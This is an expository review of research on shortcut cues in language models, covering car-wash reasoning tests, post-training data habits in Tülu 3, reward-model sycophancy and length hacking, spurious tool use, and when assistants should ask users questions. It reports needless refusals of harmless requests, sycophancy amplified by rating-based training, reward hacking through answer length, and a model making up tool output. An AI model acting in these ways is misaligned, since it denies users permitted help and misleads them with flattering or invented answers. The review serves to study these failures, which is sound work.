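These drops probably overstate how much the models rely on familiar answers. Rejecting every listed option is harder than recognising a correct one, even for someone who understands the medicine, so accuracy would likely fall somewhat even if the models used no shortcut. The smaller drop for reasoning models is still informative, because all six models faced the same alteration. But these models date from 2024 and early 2025, so their scores are a poor guide to current models' abilities.

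### Walking to the car wash

The best evidence on newer models comes from a question that spread on social media in February 2026. A user wants to wash his car at a car wash 50 metres away and asks whether to walk or drive. The short distance is a cue for walking, but he has to drive because the car must be at the car wash. All four assistants in the original post recommended walking. *The Model Says Walk* (Li, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) reports that the company Opper AI then tried the question on 53 models, and only five answered correctly every time.

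Li and colleagues examined seven models with public weights, which let them calculate how strongly each model favours one answer over the other. They asked about trips to a car wash and to a coffee shop, at distances from 10 metres to 100 kilometres. Walking to the coffee shop makes sense if it is close, but a model that properly accounted for needing the car would favour driving to the car wash at every distance.

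None of the seven behaved like this. Their preference for walking fell with distance in much the same way for both errands, and needing the car only lowered it by a roughly constant amount. Six models switched to driving only beyond a certain distance, which was between 200 metres and 3 kilometres depending on the model. The effects of distance and needing the car seem to add up, like the two weighted features in the logistic regression example, so a strong enough cue can outweigh the fact that should decide the answer.

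The seventh model, GPT-OSS-120B, recommended driving at every distance because its preference for walking was weak to begin with, even for coffee 10 metres away. Its correct answer to the original question is not good evidence that it reasoned about the car, because a model that always recommended driving would also answer correctly.

To distinguish these possibilities, Li and colleagues built a test of 100 *minimal pairs*, two inputs that differ in one feature only. The cue stays the same, while a small edit removes the constraint and reverses the right answer. For instance, one edit changes a couch, which is too heavy to carry, into a lamp. At least four out of five human raters had to agree on the right answer to each version. The score is called selectivity:

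selectivity = P(constrained choice when the constraint applies) − P(constrained choice when it does not)

The constrained choice is the one the constraint requires, such as driving to the car wash. A model scores 1 if it always gets both versions right and 0 if it ignores the constraint, whichever answer it tends to give. The table shows results for seven of the ten models and for the human raters.

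| Model | Right when the constraint applies | Right when it does not | Selectivity |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 99% | 88% | 0.88 |
| DeepSeek R1 | 96% | 88% | 0.84 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 99% | 83% | 0.83 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 100% | 82% | 0.82 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 94% | 77% | 0.71 |
| GPT-5.4 | 92% | 69% | 0.61 |
| Llama 4 Scout | 80% | 61% | 0.41 |
| Human raters | 96% | 90% | 0.87 |

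Every model made more mistakes when the constraint was absent than when it applied. Claude Opus 4.6 almost never missed a constraint, but in 18% of trials it acted on one that was not there. These models may have learned to prefer the cautious option, which is also a shortcut. A model that used it would score well on a test made only of trick questions. The human figures are probably too high for a fair comparison, because the same ratings determined which questions stayed in the test.

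The original problem also remains. Models were weakest when an object had to be at the destination, as with the car wash. When that constraint applied, they chose correctly in 73% of cases, compared with 92% or more for other kinds of constraint. The average model recommended driving only 46% of the time when asked whether to walk or drive across the street to have new tyres put on a car.

Results from a broader set of questions in the same study suggest that the cue causes many of these errors. Nineteen scenarios came in versions with a strong, a medium and a weak cue, and the right answer was the same in all three. Average accuracy was 70.0% with the strong cue, 76.1% with the medium cue and 84.3% with the weak cue.

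### Do larger and reasoning models still take shortcuts?

Scale and reasoning seem to reduce reliance on cues without removing it. Of these tests, *Would You Walk to the Car Wash?* (Wu, Xue and colleagues, 2026) covers the most recent models. It contains 1,145 questions about tasks that cannot work, such as carrying water in a slotted spoon or filling up an electric car at a petrol station. The cue is the numbers in each question, which suggest a calculation, but the correct response depends on whether the task is possible. A model passes only if it points out the problem and does not then give a plan or a result.

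Claude Opus 4.7 did best, passing 54.8% of the questions, up from 44.5% for Claude Opus 4.6. GPT-5.5 passed 45.5%, up from 41.2% for GPT-5.4. But eight of the twelve models passed less than 30%. Pass rates were lower on questions with more irrelevant numbers, which again suggests that the cue contributed to the errors.

These figures are not failure rates for everyday use, because Wu and colleagues tested the questions on a strong model and kept the ones it got wrong. The test also has no matching questions in which the task is possible, so it cannot show whether a model objects too often. Li and colleagues found that this can change how models rank, and the rankings in the two studies differ. DeepSeek V4 Pro had the highest selectivity on the minimal pairs but passed only 14.4% of Wu and colleagues' questions, fewer than the older DeepSeek R1 (23.8%).

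Size alone does not solve the problem. In the car-wash experiment, the preference for walking did not decline steadily with model size, and all the Qwen3 models, which ranged from 4 to 32 billion weights, preferred walking. The larger GPT-OSS model recommended driving while the smaller one recommended walking, but this was because the larger model had a weaker preference for walking, not because it responded better to the constraint.

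The evidence on whether reasoning helps is also mixed. Reasoning models lost the least accuracy on the altered exam questions, and DeepSeek R1 came second on the minimal pairs. But when Li and colleagues told four models to think step by step, selectivity changed by no more than 0.013. This may be because a model can reason at length about the wrong thing. DeepSeek R1 went ahead with 59.7% of Wu and colleagues' impossible tasks without raising the problem.

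Other models identified the problem and went ahead anyway. GLM-5.1 did this in 44.0% of all cases and missed the problem in 28.6%. When Wu and colleagues took cases of this kind and asked models about the fact they had failed to apply, without the misleading task, the models could often supply it. Mentioning the deciding fact therefore does not prove that a model used it.

The rest of the prompt can matter as much as the model. Jo (2026), in *Prompt Architecture Determines Reasoning Quality*, put the car-wash question to Claude Sonnet 4.5 twenty times per condition. The model never answered correctly when given only the question. Adding a user profile with relevant facts (the car's model, its location and where it was parked) raised the success rate to only 30%. Instructions to set out the situation and the task before answering raised it to 85%.

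*Prompt Complexity Dilutes Structured Reasoning* (2026) reports results for the same kind of instructions on the newer Claude Sonnet 4.6. On their own, the instructions led to the right answer in all 100 trials. Inside two versions of a longer prompt like those in commercial products, the success rate fell to 0% for one and 30% for the other, with 20 trials each. Both studies concern a single question, so the exact percentages may not carry over to others. Still, the results make it risky to judge an assistant by how its model answers a short test question without the longer prompt.

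## How do shortcuts enter an assistant during post-training?

An assistant can pick up habits from the text it first learns to predict, and post-training can add more. Developers use post-training to teach a model when to refuse, write code, contradict the user or search the web, and they usually combine many separate data sets to do so. Murray, Qi and colleagues (2026) argue in *Chunky Post-Training* that each of these data sets, or chunks, also contains accidental patterns, such as a recurring word or a fixed question format. If a pattern accompanies a behaviour throughout one data set, it can trigger that behaviour elsewhere.

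When asked whether 5 + 8 = 13, Anthropic's Claude Haiku 4.5 replies that this is incorrect and that the correct answer is 5 + 8 = 13. The model can evidently do the sum, but something in the question seems to trigger a habit of correcting people, which would be useful if the user were wrong. When a parent had accidentally locked a child in a room, Claude Opus 4.5 could treat the parent's message as a riddle and answer that the boy was a donkey.

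### Examples that do not show where to stop

Each case a classifier handles usually has a correct label. The patient in an X-ray either has pneumonia or does not, even if doctors find it hard to tell. According to Murray and colleagues, post-training data differ because they demonstrate a behaviour without specifying when that behaviour should stop.

A clear case comes from Tülu 3, an assistant that the research institute Ai2 built on Meta's Llama 3.1. Ai2 has published all of its training data, so outsiders can look for the source of a fault. One data set contains about 11,000 prompts that teach the model to push back against users. About 250 of these ask when someone invented something he did not invent, such as when James Watt invented the airplane, and the example answers correct the mistake. Tülu 3 learned to correct such mistakes, but it also wrongly denied that Benjamin Franklin invented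 the lightning rod.

The cue here is the format of the question, but the correct answer depends on whether the person really made the invention. In all 250 examples the person had not made it, so denying every invention in this format fits the examples as well as checking the facts does.

The contrast with classifiers is partly a matter of degree. Nothing in the pictures of stars and moons marked shape as the intended feature either, but anyone can label a new picture of a star, while reasonable people may disagree about whether an answer needed a piece of code. The appointment question is also easy to judge, because the answer can be checked against the roster, but it is harder to say exactly when an assistant should mention a user's profession.

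### Searching for misplaced behaviour

Murray and colleagues built a search tool called SURF (Surfacing Unintended Response Failures) to find such faults before users do. It needs only a model's answers, so it also works on commercial models whose weights and training data are secret. The person running it describes a fault in words, such as contradicting a user who is right.

SURF works with *attributes*, short descriptions of a prompt such as "The query is in Russian". The researchers had a language model extract them from Tülu 3's training prompts. In the first round, SURF draws up to five attributes at random, and a language model writes a prompt that fits all of them. It typically makes 360 prompts this way. The model under test answers them, and another model acts as judge and scores each answer from 0 to 100, with scores above 70 for unambiguous failures. SURF keeps the prompts with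 the highest scores and uses them to weight the attributes for the next round:

weight of an attribute = sum of the scores of all kept prompts that have it

Suppose SURF has kept three prompts with scores of 90, 80 and 40. If the first two use formal vocabulary and the third is about cooking, formal vocabulary gets a weight of 170 and cooking gets 40. The next round is more than four times as likely to draw formal vocabulary as cooking. The search runs for up to 20 rounds and concentrates on combinations that make the model fail. Separate searches tend to settle on different combinations, so the researchers typically ran 15 in parallel.

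They searched for five faults in seven models. The table shows three of the faults, with the percentage of 75 final outputs that the judge counted as failures.

| Model | Needless code | Unwarranted contradiction | Needless refusal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 28% | 52% | 100% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 15% | 39% | 100% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 32% | 9% | 1% |
| GPT-5.1 | 0% | 23% | 100% |
| Gemini 3 | 12% | 12% | 13% |
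| Grok 4.1 mini | 4% | 13% | 100% |
| Tülu 3 | 47% | 85% | 97% |

These percentages are shares of the 75 worst outputs that SURF found among tens of thousands of prompts, and the judge's instructions favoured surprising answers, so they don't measure how often a model fails in ordinary use. A score of 100% means that the search found at least 75 failures, but such failures could still be very rare among real questions. A low score is more informative, because it means that an extensive search found few failures. But Opus 4.5 also served as the judge, at least for contradictions, and may have been lenient towards its own answers.

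The failures were repeatable. Murray and colleagues took the top 45 prompts from a search, reworded each in 20 ways, and sampled 100 answers to each version. In most of these tests, the model still failed tens of percent of the time, only slightly less often than with the original wording.

Researchers can find a failure without learning which cue caused it. GPT-5.1 answered a list of suggestions for sunny, rainy and snowy days with a computer program. A plausible explanation is that the word "if" kept recurring, but OpenAI has not published the training data that could confirm it. The arithmetic failure is even harder to explain. Haiku 4.5 answered no in all 20 trials of "Is 2+5=7?" and of "Is it correct that 2+5=7?", but never when the question began "Is it true that". Murray and colleagues tried dozens of versions and saw no clear pattern in the wording.

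### Tracing an answer to its training data

With Tülu 3, they could go further. Their second tool, TURF (Tracing Unintended Responses via Features), starts from a bad answer and looks for the training examples that might have taught it. Beforehand, a language model describes every training prompt and every training answer with ten attributes each. Software turns these descriptions into numerical representations, and sorts those of the prompts into 25,000 clusters, so that "informal tone" and "casual register" count as the same thing. The tracing itself has four steps:

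1. One language model describes the bad answer without knowing what is wrong with it. Another, which does know, picks the attributes most responsible for the fault.
2. TURF finds the 1,000 attributes of training answers that are most similar to each of these.
3. It looks up the prompts that belong to those training answers and counts how often each cluster of prompt attributes occurs.
4. Among the attributes of the prompt that caused the failure, it names the one with the highest count as the likely trigger.

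SURF had found that Tülu 3 sometimes wrote unrequested code when a prompt used formal language. TURF identified "highly formal and elaborate vocabulary" as the trigger, with a count of 831 out of 1,000. A word count supports this. "Elucidate" appears about 2,000 times in the training data, and 85% of those uses are in a single coding data set.

The word count matters because TURF's own count does not adjust for how common an attribute is overall. An attribute found in most training prompts, such as being written as a question, would get a high count for almost any behaviour. TURF is therefore good at suggesting a cause, but confirming it requires another kind of evidence.

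Very few training examples can be enough to teach an assistant a shortcut. Tülu 3 sometimes attributes other companies' models to Ai2, probably because 220 of its roughly 940,000 training prompts teach it who made it. It also refuses harmless questions about the iPhone 13, because in several training examples the assistant refuses to give technical details of that phone.

### When the format changes the score

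Some of these habits reduce accuracy. Murray and colleagues took 1,500 logic questions from BIG-Bench, a collection of test tasks, and rewrote them in the style of Tülu 3's data-extraction exercises, with phrases such as "You will be shown" and headings such as "Context:". In training, prompts in that style asked for very short answers. The rewritten questions did not, but Tülu 3 used 70% fewer tokens (the word fragments a model writes in), often gave a single word without showing its reasoning, and was 14% less accurate.

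The same change barely affected Qwen2-7B, a model from Alibaba, so the rewritten questions were probably no harder. But Qwen2 differs from Tülu 3 in more than its post-training data, so a version of Tülu 3 trained without the extraction exercises would have been a better comparison.

Tülu 3 learned a similar shortcut in maths. In one of its maths data sets, 23% of the prompts contain LaTeX, a notation for typesetting formulas, compared with 0.07% in the other maths sets. In that same set, 65% of the answers use a Python module for algebra. Tülu 3 cannot run Python, so when it imitates these answers it makes up the module's output. Adding LaTeX to maths questions without changing their content made it use the module 50% more often, and its accuracy fell.

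### Removing and adding examples

The best evidence that the training data cause these faults comes from experiments that changed the data. For the invention questions, Murray and colleagues trained a series of models with different numbers of false inventions that the answer denies and true inventions that it accepts. Removing false inventions or adding true ones made the models deny fewer true inventions. All the models still correctly denied more than 90% of the false ones.

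Leaving out the rest of the data set on pushing back also made the models less likely to contradict true statements. So a fault may depend on several data sets together, and a developer who checks each one separately could miss it.

Tülu 3 often ends its answers to two-part maths questions with "I hope it is correct", a harmless habit. Over 100,000 of its training examples end the same way. Models trained on the same examples without the phrase never used it, so the habit did not come from the earlier training on general text.

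Later stages of Tülu 3's post-training strengthened some of these habits and weakened others, but generally did not remove them. After the example answers, its developers trained the model on preferences and then used reinforcement learning on tasks that a program can check. All three sizes of Tülu 3, from 8 to 405 billion weights, were trained on the same example answers and learned the habits that the researchers measured, although the smallest did so most consistently.

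Adding text before the question weakened these shortcuts. Earlier conversation turns made Tülu 3 less likely to deny true inventions, even when those turns were themselves examples of denials. Anthropic's published instructions for its Claude models also greatly reduced the failures that SURF could find. The researchers suggest that a model learns a habit from short, isolated questions, and that extra text makes a prompt less like those questions. If so, a personalised assistant, which receives a profile and memories along with the question, may show fewer of these particular faults than the same model without them. It could still have habits learned from prompts that contain profiles.

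### Sentence structure as a cue to the subject

A cue can also be more abstract than a word or a heading. In *Learning the Wrong Lessons*, Shaib, Suriyakumar and colleagues (2025) studied whether models link a subject with a grammatical pattern, meaning a fixed sequence of parts of speech. They further trained three sizes of Ai2's OLMo 2 on 21,606 sentences about facts from Wikipedia. Each type of fact, such as the country a place belongs to, had its own grammatical pattern.

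The largest model completed 94% of the facts correctly when the sentence used the usual pattern for its subject, but only 40% when it used another subject's pattern. Replacing key words in the usual pattern with antonyms reversed the meaning but left accuracy at 93%. Replacing them with random words of the right grammatical type reduced accuracy to 13%, so the pattern alone was not enough. Larger models coped better with a paraphrase that kept the meaning and changed the grammar, but did no better with another subject's pattern.

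This is good evidence that a model can learn such a cue, but weaker evidence that it would rely on the cue over a clear meaning. Shaib and colleagues wrote the sentences as vague statements that one thing was associated with another, to avoid giving the subject away. The grammatical pattern was therefore one of the few clues to which fact the model should supply.

Shaib and colleagues also tested existing models on tasks such as judging whether a message is positive or negative. When they replaced words in the instructions with synonyms, GPT-4o got 69% right with instructions they classed as familiar and 36% with the others. But they classed instructions as familiar if the model had answered correctly with the original wording, so a model would probably do better on that group with synonyms too, whether or not it relied on grammar. Separately, they call their GPT-4o results speculative because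 they could not confirm what OpenAI had trained it on.

### Example answers compared with preference training

Shuieh, Singhal and colleagues (2025), in *Assessing Robustness to Spurious Correlations in Post-Training Language Models*, compared how misleading data affects supervised fine-tuning, in which a model imitates good answers, and preference training. The preference methods were DPO and KTO, which train the model directly on people's judgements of answers. They planted nine artificial patterns in either 10% or 90% of the training data and trained 162 Llama models in three sizes. The table gives average accuracy at 10% and then at 90% for five of the patterns.

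| Planted pattern | Supervised | DPO | KTO |
|---|---|---|---|
| Good answers decline to answer | 46.5% → 10.8% | 30.9% → 28.4% | 30.7% → 20.0% |
| Answers come from the last 70% of the text | 43.9% → 32.0% | 30.5% → 30.1% | 30.2% → 29.0% |
| Good answers contain a date | 39.9% → 42.3% | 31.1% → 30.2% | 30.4% → 31.7% |
| Good maths solutions contain a certain word | 55.1% → 56.7% | 77.5% → 78.1% | 80.2% → 80.7% |
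| Maths answers lie between 1 and 5 | 53.8% → 64.3% | 78.7% → 77.9% | 80.0% → 75.1% |

The first three rows concern questions about a text. The date in the third row is part of the answer, such as a year, not the calendar day on which someone asks. The largest drop by far came when the models learned by imitation and declining to answer was nearly always the good response. Most of the other changes were small, and some were improvements.

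These results do not show that the models ignored the other patterns. The planted date or word was in the answer, and an unnecessary date need not make an answer wrong, so a model could have learned the habit without losing accuracy. Checking this would have required counting how often the models added such dates.

Shuieh and colleagues conclude that no method is best for every task, and the table supports this. It is weaker evidence of which method better resists misleading patterns, because the supervised models were trained more heavily. They went through the data three times, while the others went through it once, and their learning rate (the size of each adjustment) was four to seven times as high. Their larger changes may simply reflect this difference in training.

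### What raters reward

Many developers instead use preference judgements to train a *reward model*, which predicts how highly people would rate an answer and supplies the reward for reinforcement learning. The reward model can also learn shortcuts. *Rectifying Shortcut Behaviors in Preference-based Reward Learning* (2025) lists length, an agreeable tone and sycophancy (going along with the user's views) among the features that such models rely on because highly rated answers in the training data tend to have them.

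Suppose that people compare pairs of answers that are equally accurate, and prefer the one that agrees with the user 60% of the time. The usual method gives each answer a score, so that:

P(A preferred to B) = 1 / (1 + e^−(score of A − score of B))

To match the 60%, the agreeing answer needs a score higher by log(0.6 / 0.4), or about 0.41. Reinforcement learning then raises the assistant's average score, with a penalty for moving away from its original behaviour. At the optimum, this multiplies the original odds of agreeing by e^(0.41/β), where β is the strength of the penalty. An assistant that initially agreed half the time would agree about 69% of the time with β = 0.5, and 98% of the time with β = 0.1. A mild preference among raters can thus lead the assistant to agree almost every time. Actual training rarely reaches the optimum, and actual answers differ in more than one respect, so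 these numbers only illustrate the direction of the effect.

*How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy* (2026) analyses the same kind of training, and measures sycophancy by how far an assistant endorses a false belief that the user's message reveals. *Semantic Reward Collapse and the Preservation of Epistemic Integrity* (2026) reports that Sharma and colleagues found sycophancy in five leading assistants and a measurable tendency among human raters to favour answers that match the user's views over accurate ones.

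Answer length can also become a shortcut. Longer answers often get higher ratings because they contain more of what the user needs. The survey *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (2026) argues that a single score can represent length more easily than whether an answer is suitably concise, so training gives length too much weight. Classifiers similarly favour whichever feature is easier to read. The survey adds that DPO, which has no separate reward model, also produces length shortcuts when training runs longer.

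It is less clear whether more ratings would help. *Via Negativa for AI Alignment* (2026) argues that no amount of preference data can remove sycophancy, because a comparison of two answers doesn't show whether the preferred one was better or only more agreeable. This is convincing for more data of the same kind, since if raters prefer the agreeable answer 60% of the time, a million comparisons produce the same score gap as a thousand. But developers could collect comparisons in which the agreeable answer is wrong and the raters have the facts to see it. The invention experiments suggest that such balancing examples can work, although those experiments used example answers, not ratings.

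Researchers also disagree about what the assistant learns from this training. *Gotta Catch them all* (2026) compared a model's internal activity in different modes of sycophancy, and found that its usual behaviour was closer to avoiding conflict than to seeking approval. Ratings could still cause the model to avoid conflict, because people may give lower ratings to answers that contradict them.

In the appointment example, a rater might see a question about a Tuesday morning and two answers, one warning that the user will be at work and one saying that she is free. If the rater does not check the roster, the warning will probably look more sensible. The reward model would then learn to favour the weekday rule.

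### Searching the web because of a label

Reinforcement learning can also teach a shortcut even when the reward is accurate. In *Spurious Tool Use*, Yang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) trained a model that could search the web or run Python code. They used 500 factual questions, for which searching helps, and 500 maths problems, for which code helps. They added a cue to every factual question, such as a line that looked like a reference to a web index. They rewarded the model only for a correct final answer.

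They then gave the trained model maths problems with and without the cue, as minimal pairs, and measured:

effect of the cue = search rate with the cue − search rate without it

The web-index line raised the search rate from 0.9% to 40.1% on simple maths problems and from 2.7% to 22.6% on harder ones. Two other cues that suggested searching or citing sources also had clear effects. A needless search often leaves the final answer correct, so the reward does little to discourage it, and a test that checks only final answers can miss the habit. But the habit was not always harmless, since the trained model got 81.6% of the simple problems right with one cue, an instruction to put the final answer between two tags, compared with 93.4% without it.

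The reverse experiment had almost no effect. When the maths problems carried a cue that suggested programming, the model did not start running needless code on factual questions. Yang and colleagues attribute this to the model's accuracy on maths, which hardly changed during training, while its accuracy on factual questions rose from about 45% to 75%. They conclude that a model associates a cue with a tool only once it has learned to use that tool well.

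The meaning of the cues also mattered. Attaching the programming cues to the factual questions raised needless searches by at most 3.5 percentage points, even though the model had learned to search. The model seems to learn a link more easily when the cue already suggests the behaviour, which fits the idea that earlier training makes some features easier to use than others.

The effect also depended on how reliably the cue predicted the task. When all the examples with the tag instruction were factual questions, the instruction raised needless searches on the harder maths problems by 21.7 points. The increase was 11.7 points when 80% of those examples were factual questions and zero when 70% were. This may help explain how 250 invention questions, whose example answers always denied the invention, could influence a model trained on about 940,000 examples.

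Yang and colleagues tested one model with 7 billion weights and trained it once for each condition, so the sharp drop between 80% and 70% may not appear in other models or repeated runs. The explanation based on what the model had already learned is supported by only two tasks, which also differ in other ways.

### From these cues to job titles and dates

None of these studies trained a model on users' occupations or on the calendar day. The closest case to occupation is in Tülu 3, where a short backstory about a character in a maths problem triggers a particular way of setting out the solution. For dates, Barzdukas, Peck and colleagues (2026), in *Demonstrating Generalization Failures via Mixtures of Conditional Policies*, deliberately trained models to answer or refuse questions according to an artificial year label. This shows that a model can learn such a rule, but not that ordinary training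 teaches it.

We can't infer that an assistant learns "nurses work weekends" in post-training without first knowing that its training data link the two. Anyone could check this for Tülu 3 by counting how many of the training answers to nurses who ask about their schedules assume weekend work. If 95 out of 100 did, the link would be as strong as those that produced needless searches. If only 60 did, the results of Yang and colleagues would suggest little effect, though they concern a different kind of cue and may not apply here.

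If the training examples did not include a roster, the assistant might keep relying on the job title when a roster is available, because no example taught it to give the roster priority. Examples with rosters would teach this only if some rosters contradicted the job title.

Like the web-index line, job titles and weekdays already suggest something about the answer, so they are more likely than an arbitrary label to become shortcuts. This also makes the source of a shortcut harder to identify, because the model learned about nurses' shifts and office hours before post-training. Researchers could test whether suspect post-training examples caused the shortcut by training the same model with and without them, as Murray and colleagues did with "I hope it is correct". If both versions assumed that the clinic nurse was working on her free Saturday, the shortcut would have come from somewhere else.

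## When is a job title or a date fair evidence?

A job title or a date can be fair evidence when the fact that decides the answer is missing, as it often is when people ask for advice. If a nurse asks whether to book an appointment tomorrow morning and the assistant does not have her roster, her job and the day of the week may be the best evidence available. A test case for a classifier, by contrast, usually contains whatever determines the right label. An X-ray shows the lungs, so a detector that relies on which hospital the X-ray came from uses weaker evidence than the image provides.

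Whether an assistant should use a job title or date as evidence depends on what other information it has or could get. The title or date may itself decide the answer. It may be irrelevant because the conversation already contains the deciding fact, or it may stand in for a fact that is missing.

### When the cue decides the answer

Some rules refer directly to a job or a date. Suppose a country lets only nurses deduct the cost of washing their uniforms from their taxable income. An assistant that ignored the user's occupation would then give wrong advice about the deduction. Similarly, if tax returns are due on 31 January, someone who asks on 30 January whether she can still file on time should get a different answer from someone who asks on 2 February.

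Even when a rule depends on a person's job or the date, the stored detail may not exactly match what the rule refers to. A profile might list "nurse" for a nursing assistant who does not qualify for a nurses' tax deduction, or for someone who left the profession last year. Similarly, today's date is not enough to show that a user has missed the tax deadline if the tax office has given them an extension.

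### When the conversation already contains the deciding fact

Once the assistant knows the deciding fact, a cue that merely goes with it should make no difference:

P(answer | fact, cue) = P(answer | fact)

Once the relevant fact is known, a job title or date may add no evidence about the right answer. If a reliable roster shows that the user is free tomorrow morning, "you can book" is right for a nurse or an office worker, on a Tuesday or a Saturday. Occupation still predicts who is free across all users, but it adds nothing to the roster. Statisticians call this conditional independence and write it as P(answer | fact, cue) = P(answer | fact), where the cue is the job title or date and P(answer | fact) is the probability that a given answer is right in cases with that fact.

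The equation concerns which answer is right, so the wording can vary. *It's (Getting) Personal* (Sampson and Bogen, 2025) describes how an assistant might adjust the complexity of its answers to a user's professional background. An assistant can reasonably explain a drug's side effects to a nurse in technical terms, as long as it does not change its advice on the dose.

The equation also assumes that the assistant can trust the fact. Suppose that the stored roster is wrong about one day in twenty, and that 98% of office workers and 58% of nurses are on duty on a given Tuesday. If the roster shows the user as free that day, Bayes' rule gives:

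P(free | roster shows free) = 0.95 × P(free) / (0.95 × P(free) + 0.05 × P(on duty))

The result is 93% for a nurse but only 28% for an office worker, for whom an error in the roster is more likely than a free Tuesday. The job title matters again because the roster is now just one piece of evidence. The assistant still shouldn't overrule the roster without comment, since it could ask the office worker to confirm the day off.

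### Knowing which details to ignore

Language models often fail to disregard irrelevant details about a user. Feng, Gan and colleagues (2026), in *How Does Personalized Memory Shape LLM Behavior?*, tested this with stored preferences instead of occupations. They gave models a request and a preference, and asked them to choose between three ways of treating the preference:

- *Dominate* means that the answer must follow the preference, as when a vegetarian asks for a restaurant.
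- *Support* means that the preference could improve the answer but general advice would also do, as with a taste for spicy food.
- *Ignore* means that the preference does not help or could mislead, such as a liking for strongly rhythmic music when the user wants something to fall asleep to.

The table shows how often people and models chose correctly, depending on which choice was right.

| | Ignore | Support | Dominate |
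|---|---|---|---|
| People | 86% | 100% | 98% |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 38% | 78% | 82% |
| GPT-4.1 | 28% | 34% | 96% |
| GPT-5 | 12% | 58% | 82% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 6% | 84% | 24% |

The prompt included an instruction to judge whether the preference applied, which made the task easier for the models than it would be in an ordinary conversation. When a request came with several preferences, GPT-5 judged all of them correctly in 2% of cases, compared with 73% for people.

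In tests by Feng and colleagues, GPT-5 was worse than GPT-4.1 at ignoring irrelevant preferences, but the smallest model, Qwen2.5-7B, was the worst of all. These results do not establish their conclusion that more capable models are worse at this. All four models tested date from 2025 or earlier, and newer ones may do better.

Models gave better answers when they considered how a user would have phrased each possible request. For example, someone who wanted rhythmic music at bedtime would probably have said so. When a user had several preferences, this approach raised the share of answers that treated all of them correctly from about 7% to 24%.

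A vegetarian's diet is fair evidence in the same way as an occupation that a tax rule refers to, while the taste in music is as irrelevant as a job title when the roster is available. But none of the three options lets the model ask a question, which is often the best choice when the deciding fact is missing.

### When the assistant can ask

Suppose the assistant has no roster, but the user knows her own shifts. Wrong advice costs her 10, for instance in wasted time or a cancellation fee, and answering a question costs her 1. In the appointment example, the weekday rule is wrong for 2% of office workers and 42% of nurses. Following it therefore costs, on average:

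office worker: 0.02 × 10 = 0.2

nurse: 0.42 × 10 = 4.2

It is worth asking the nurse a question, but not the office worker. The assistant should use the job title to decide whether to ask, then base its advice on the nurse's reply. The next table compares this policy with two simpler ones for the same 1,000 users, assuming everyone answers correctly.

| Policy | Questions asked | Wrong answers | Total cost |
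|---|---|---|---|
| Follow the weekday rule for everyone | 0 | 100 | 1,000 |
| Ask everyone | 1,000 | 0 | 1,000 |
| Ask only the nurses | 200 | 16 | 360 |

An assistant that did not know anyone's occupation would do equally badly whether it asked everyone or no one. Knowing the occupations saves 640, even though a job title is never enough to tell whether a particular nurse is free. The assistant could help the 16 office workers who still get wrong advice by saying that it assumed ordinary office hours.

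Decision theorists call the benefit of an answer its *value of information*. Dong, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Value of Information*, built this calculation into a language model's decisions about when to ask:

net value of a question = expected result with the answer − expected result without it − cost of asking

This comes to 4.2 − 1 = 3.2 for the nurse and 0.2 − 1 = −0.8 for the office worker. In their method, a language model estimates the probabilities, simulates possible replies to each question, and asks the question with the highest net value if that value is positive.

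Under this rule, the assistant asks more questions when more is at stake. Dong and colleagues tested it on guessing an animal, where a correct answer was worth 1, and on diagnosing a patient, where it was worth 10. With the same penalty per question, the rule led to several more rounds of questions about the patient than a fixed confidence threshold did. Similarly, if the penalty for a wrong answer about the appointment were 100 instead of 10, the expected penalty for an office worker would be 2, and the assistant should ask him as well.

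The method matched or beat the best manually tuned alternative in 18 of 20 conditions. It did worse when the penalty for asking questions was high. At the highest penalty, it scored −0.96, while never asking scored 0. With accurate probabilities, it should not average below 0, because it can always choose not to ask. The model probably overestimated how much its questions would help, and its confidence was a poor guide to its accuracy on the medical cases. An assistant that decides when to question nurses has the same difficulty, since nobody gives it the 42% figure.

 

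Users' replies can also be wrong, and *CAPTURE* (2026) derives a threshold that allows for this. An assistant should ask when its own chance of error exceeds the threshold, which is the penalty for asking divided by the penalty for a mistake, plus the error rate of the replies. With the figures above, the threshold is 10% if replies are always right and 15% if one in twenty is wrong. The nurse's 42% is well above both. The derivation assumes that mistaken replies are equally likely in either direction, and it provides no evidence of how accurate real users are.

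Sometimes the assistant should answer first and let the user object. *Rational Clarification by Assistive Agents via Value-of-Information Reasoning* (Nguyen-Hien, Teh and colleagues, 2026) includes this option in its calculation. If a nurse would notice a wrong assumption at once, and correcting it cost her only 2, answering first would cost 0.42 × 2 = 0.84 on average, slightly less than asking a question. If she would notice only after paying a cancellation fee, the assistant should ask.

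On household tasks, the method satisfied 56–59% of users' preferences, compared with 44% for a model trained to ask clarifying questions, and it asked about a fifth as many questions. Ordinary reasoning models asked fewer questions as they reasoned more, so more reasoning does not seem to teach a model when to ask. The users in these experiments were simulated, and real people may be less patient or less clear.

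Some questions also burden the user more than others. *When Should AI Agents Ask?* (2026) considers an assistant that works on several tasks for one person, so a question about one task uses attention that another may need. The assistant may then do better to search for the missing fact first. In the appointment example, it should check whether it has access to the roster before asking about it.

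### Too little context

An assistant can give dangerous advice if it doesn't know the user's circumstances and doesn't ask about them. In *Challenges of Evaluating LLM Safety for User Welfare*, Kempermann, Macharla Vasu and colleagues (2026) asked GPT-5, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 2.5 Pro general questions about health and money. People with professional experience in these fields wrote profiles of users with low, medium or high vulnerability. Another model then rated the safety of each answer from 1 to 7, once without a user profile and once with one.

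The answers scored about 5 (safe) when rated without a user profile, but about 3 (somewhat unsafe) when rated for highly vulnerable users. One question was how to get in shape for a big event. Advice to eat fewer calories may suit a healthy 27-year-old runner, but it could harm a 17-year-old who has just finished treatment for anorexia.

In a second experiment, the researchers added as many as five facts about the user to the question. This raised the scores for highly vulnerable users only to just under 4. The scores did not differ significantly between the facts that professionals considered most relevant and those that users said they were most likely to mention, largely because the two lists overlapped. Either five facts were too few, or the models did not make good use of them.

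The exact scores are uncertain because Kempermann and colleagues did not check the rating model against human experts. The model may have lowered its ratings partly because a profile sounded vulnerable, regardless of what the answer said. But the eating disorder example does not depend on the ratings, and it is a convincing case for finding out more about the user.

### Too much trust in context

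Giving an assistant more information can create a different problem. In *The Severance Problem*, Litvak and Leqi (2026) invented ten people and 30 requests for advice, such as how to start training for a marathon. Five models answered with and without a short summary of the person as memory. GPT-5.2 then judged the answers against the person's full profile.

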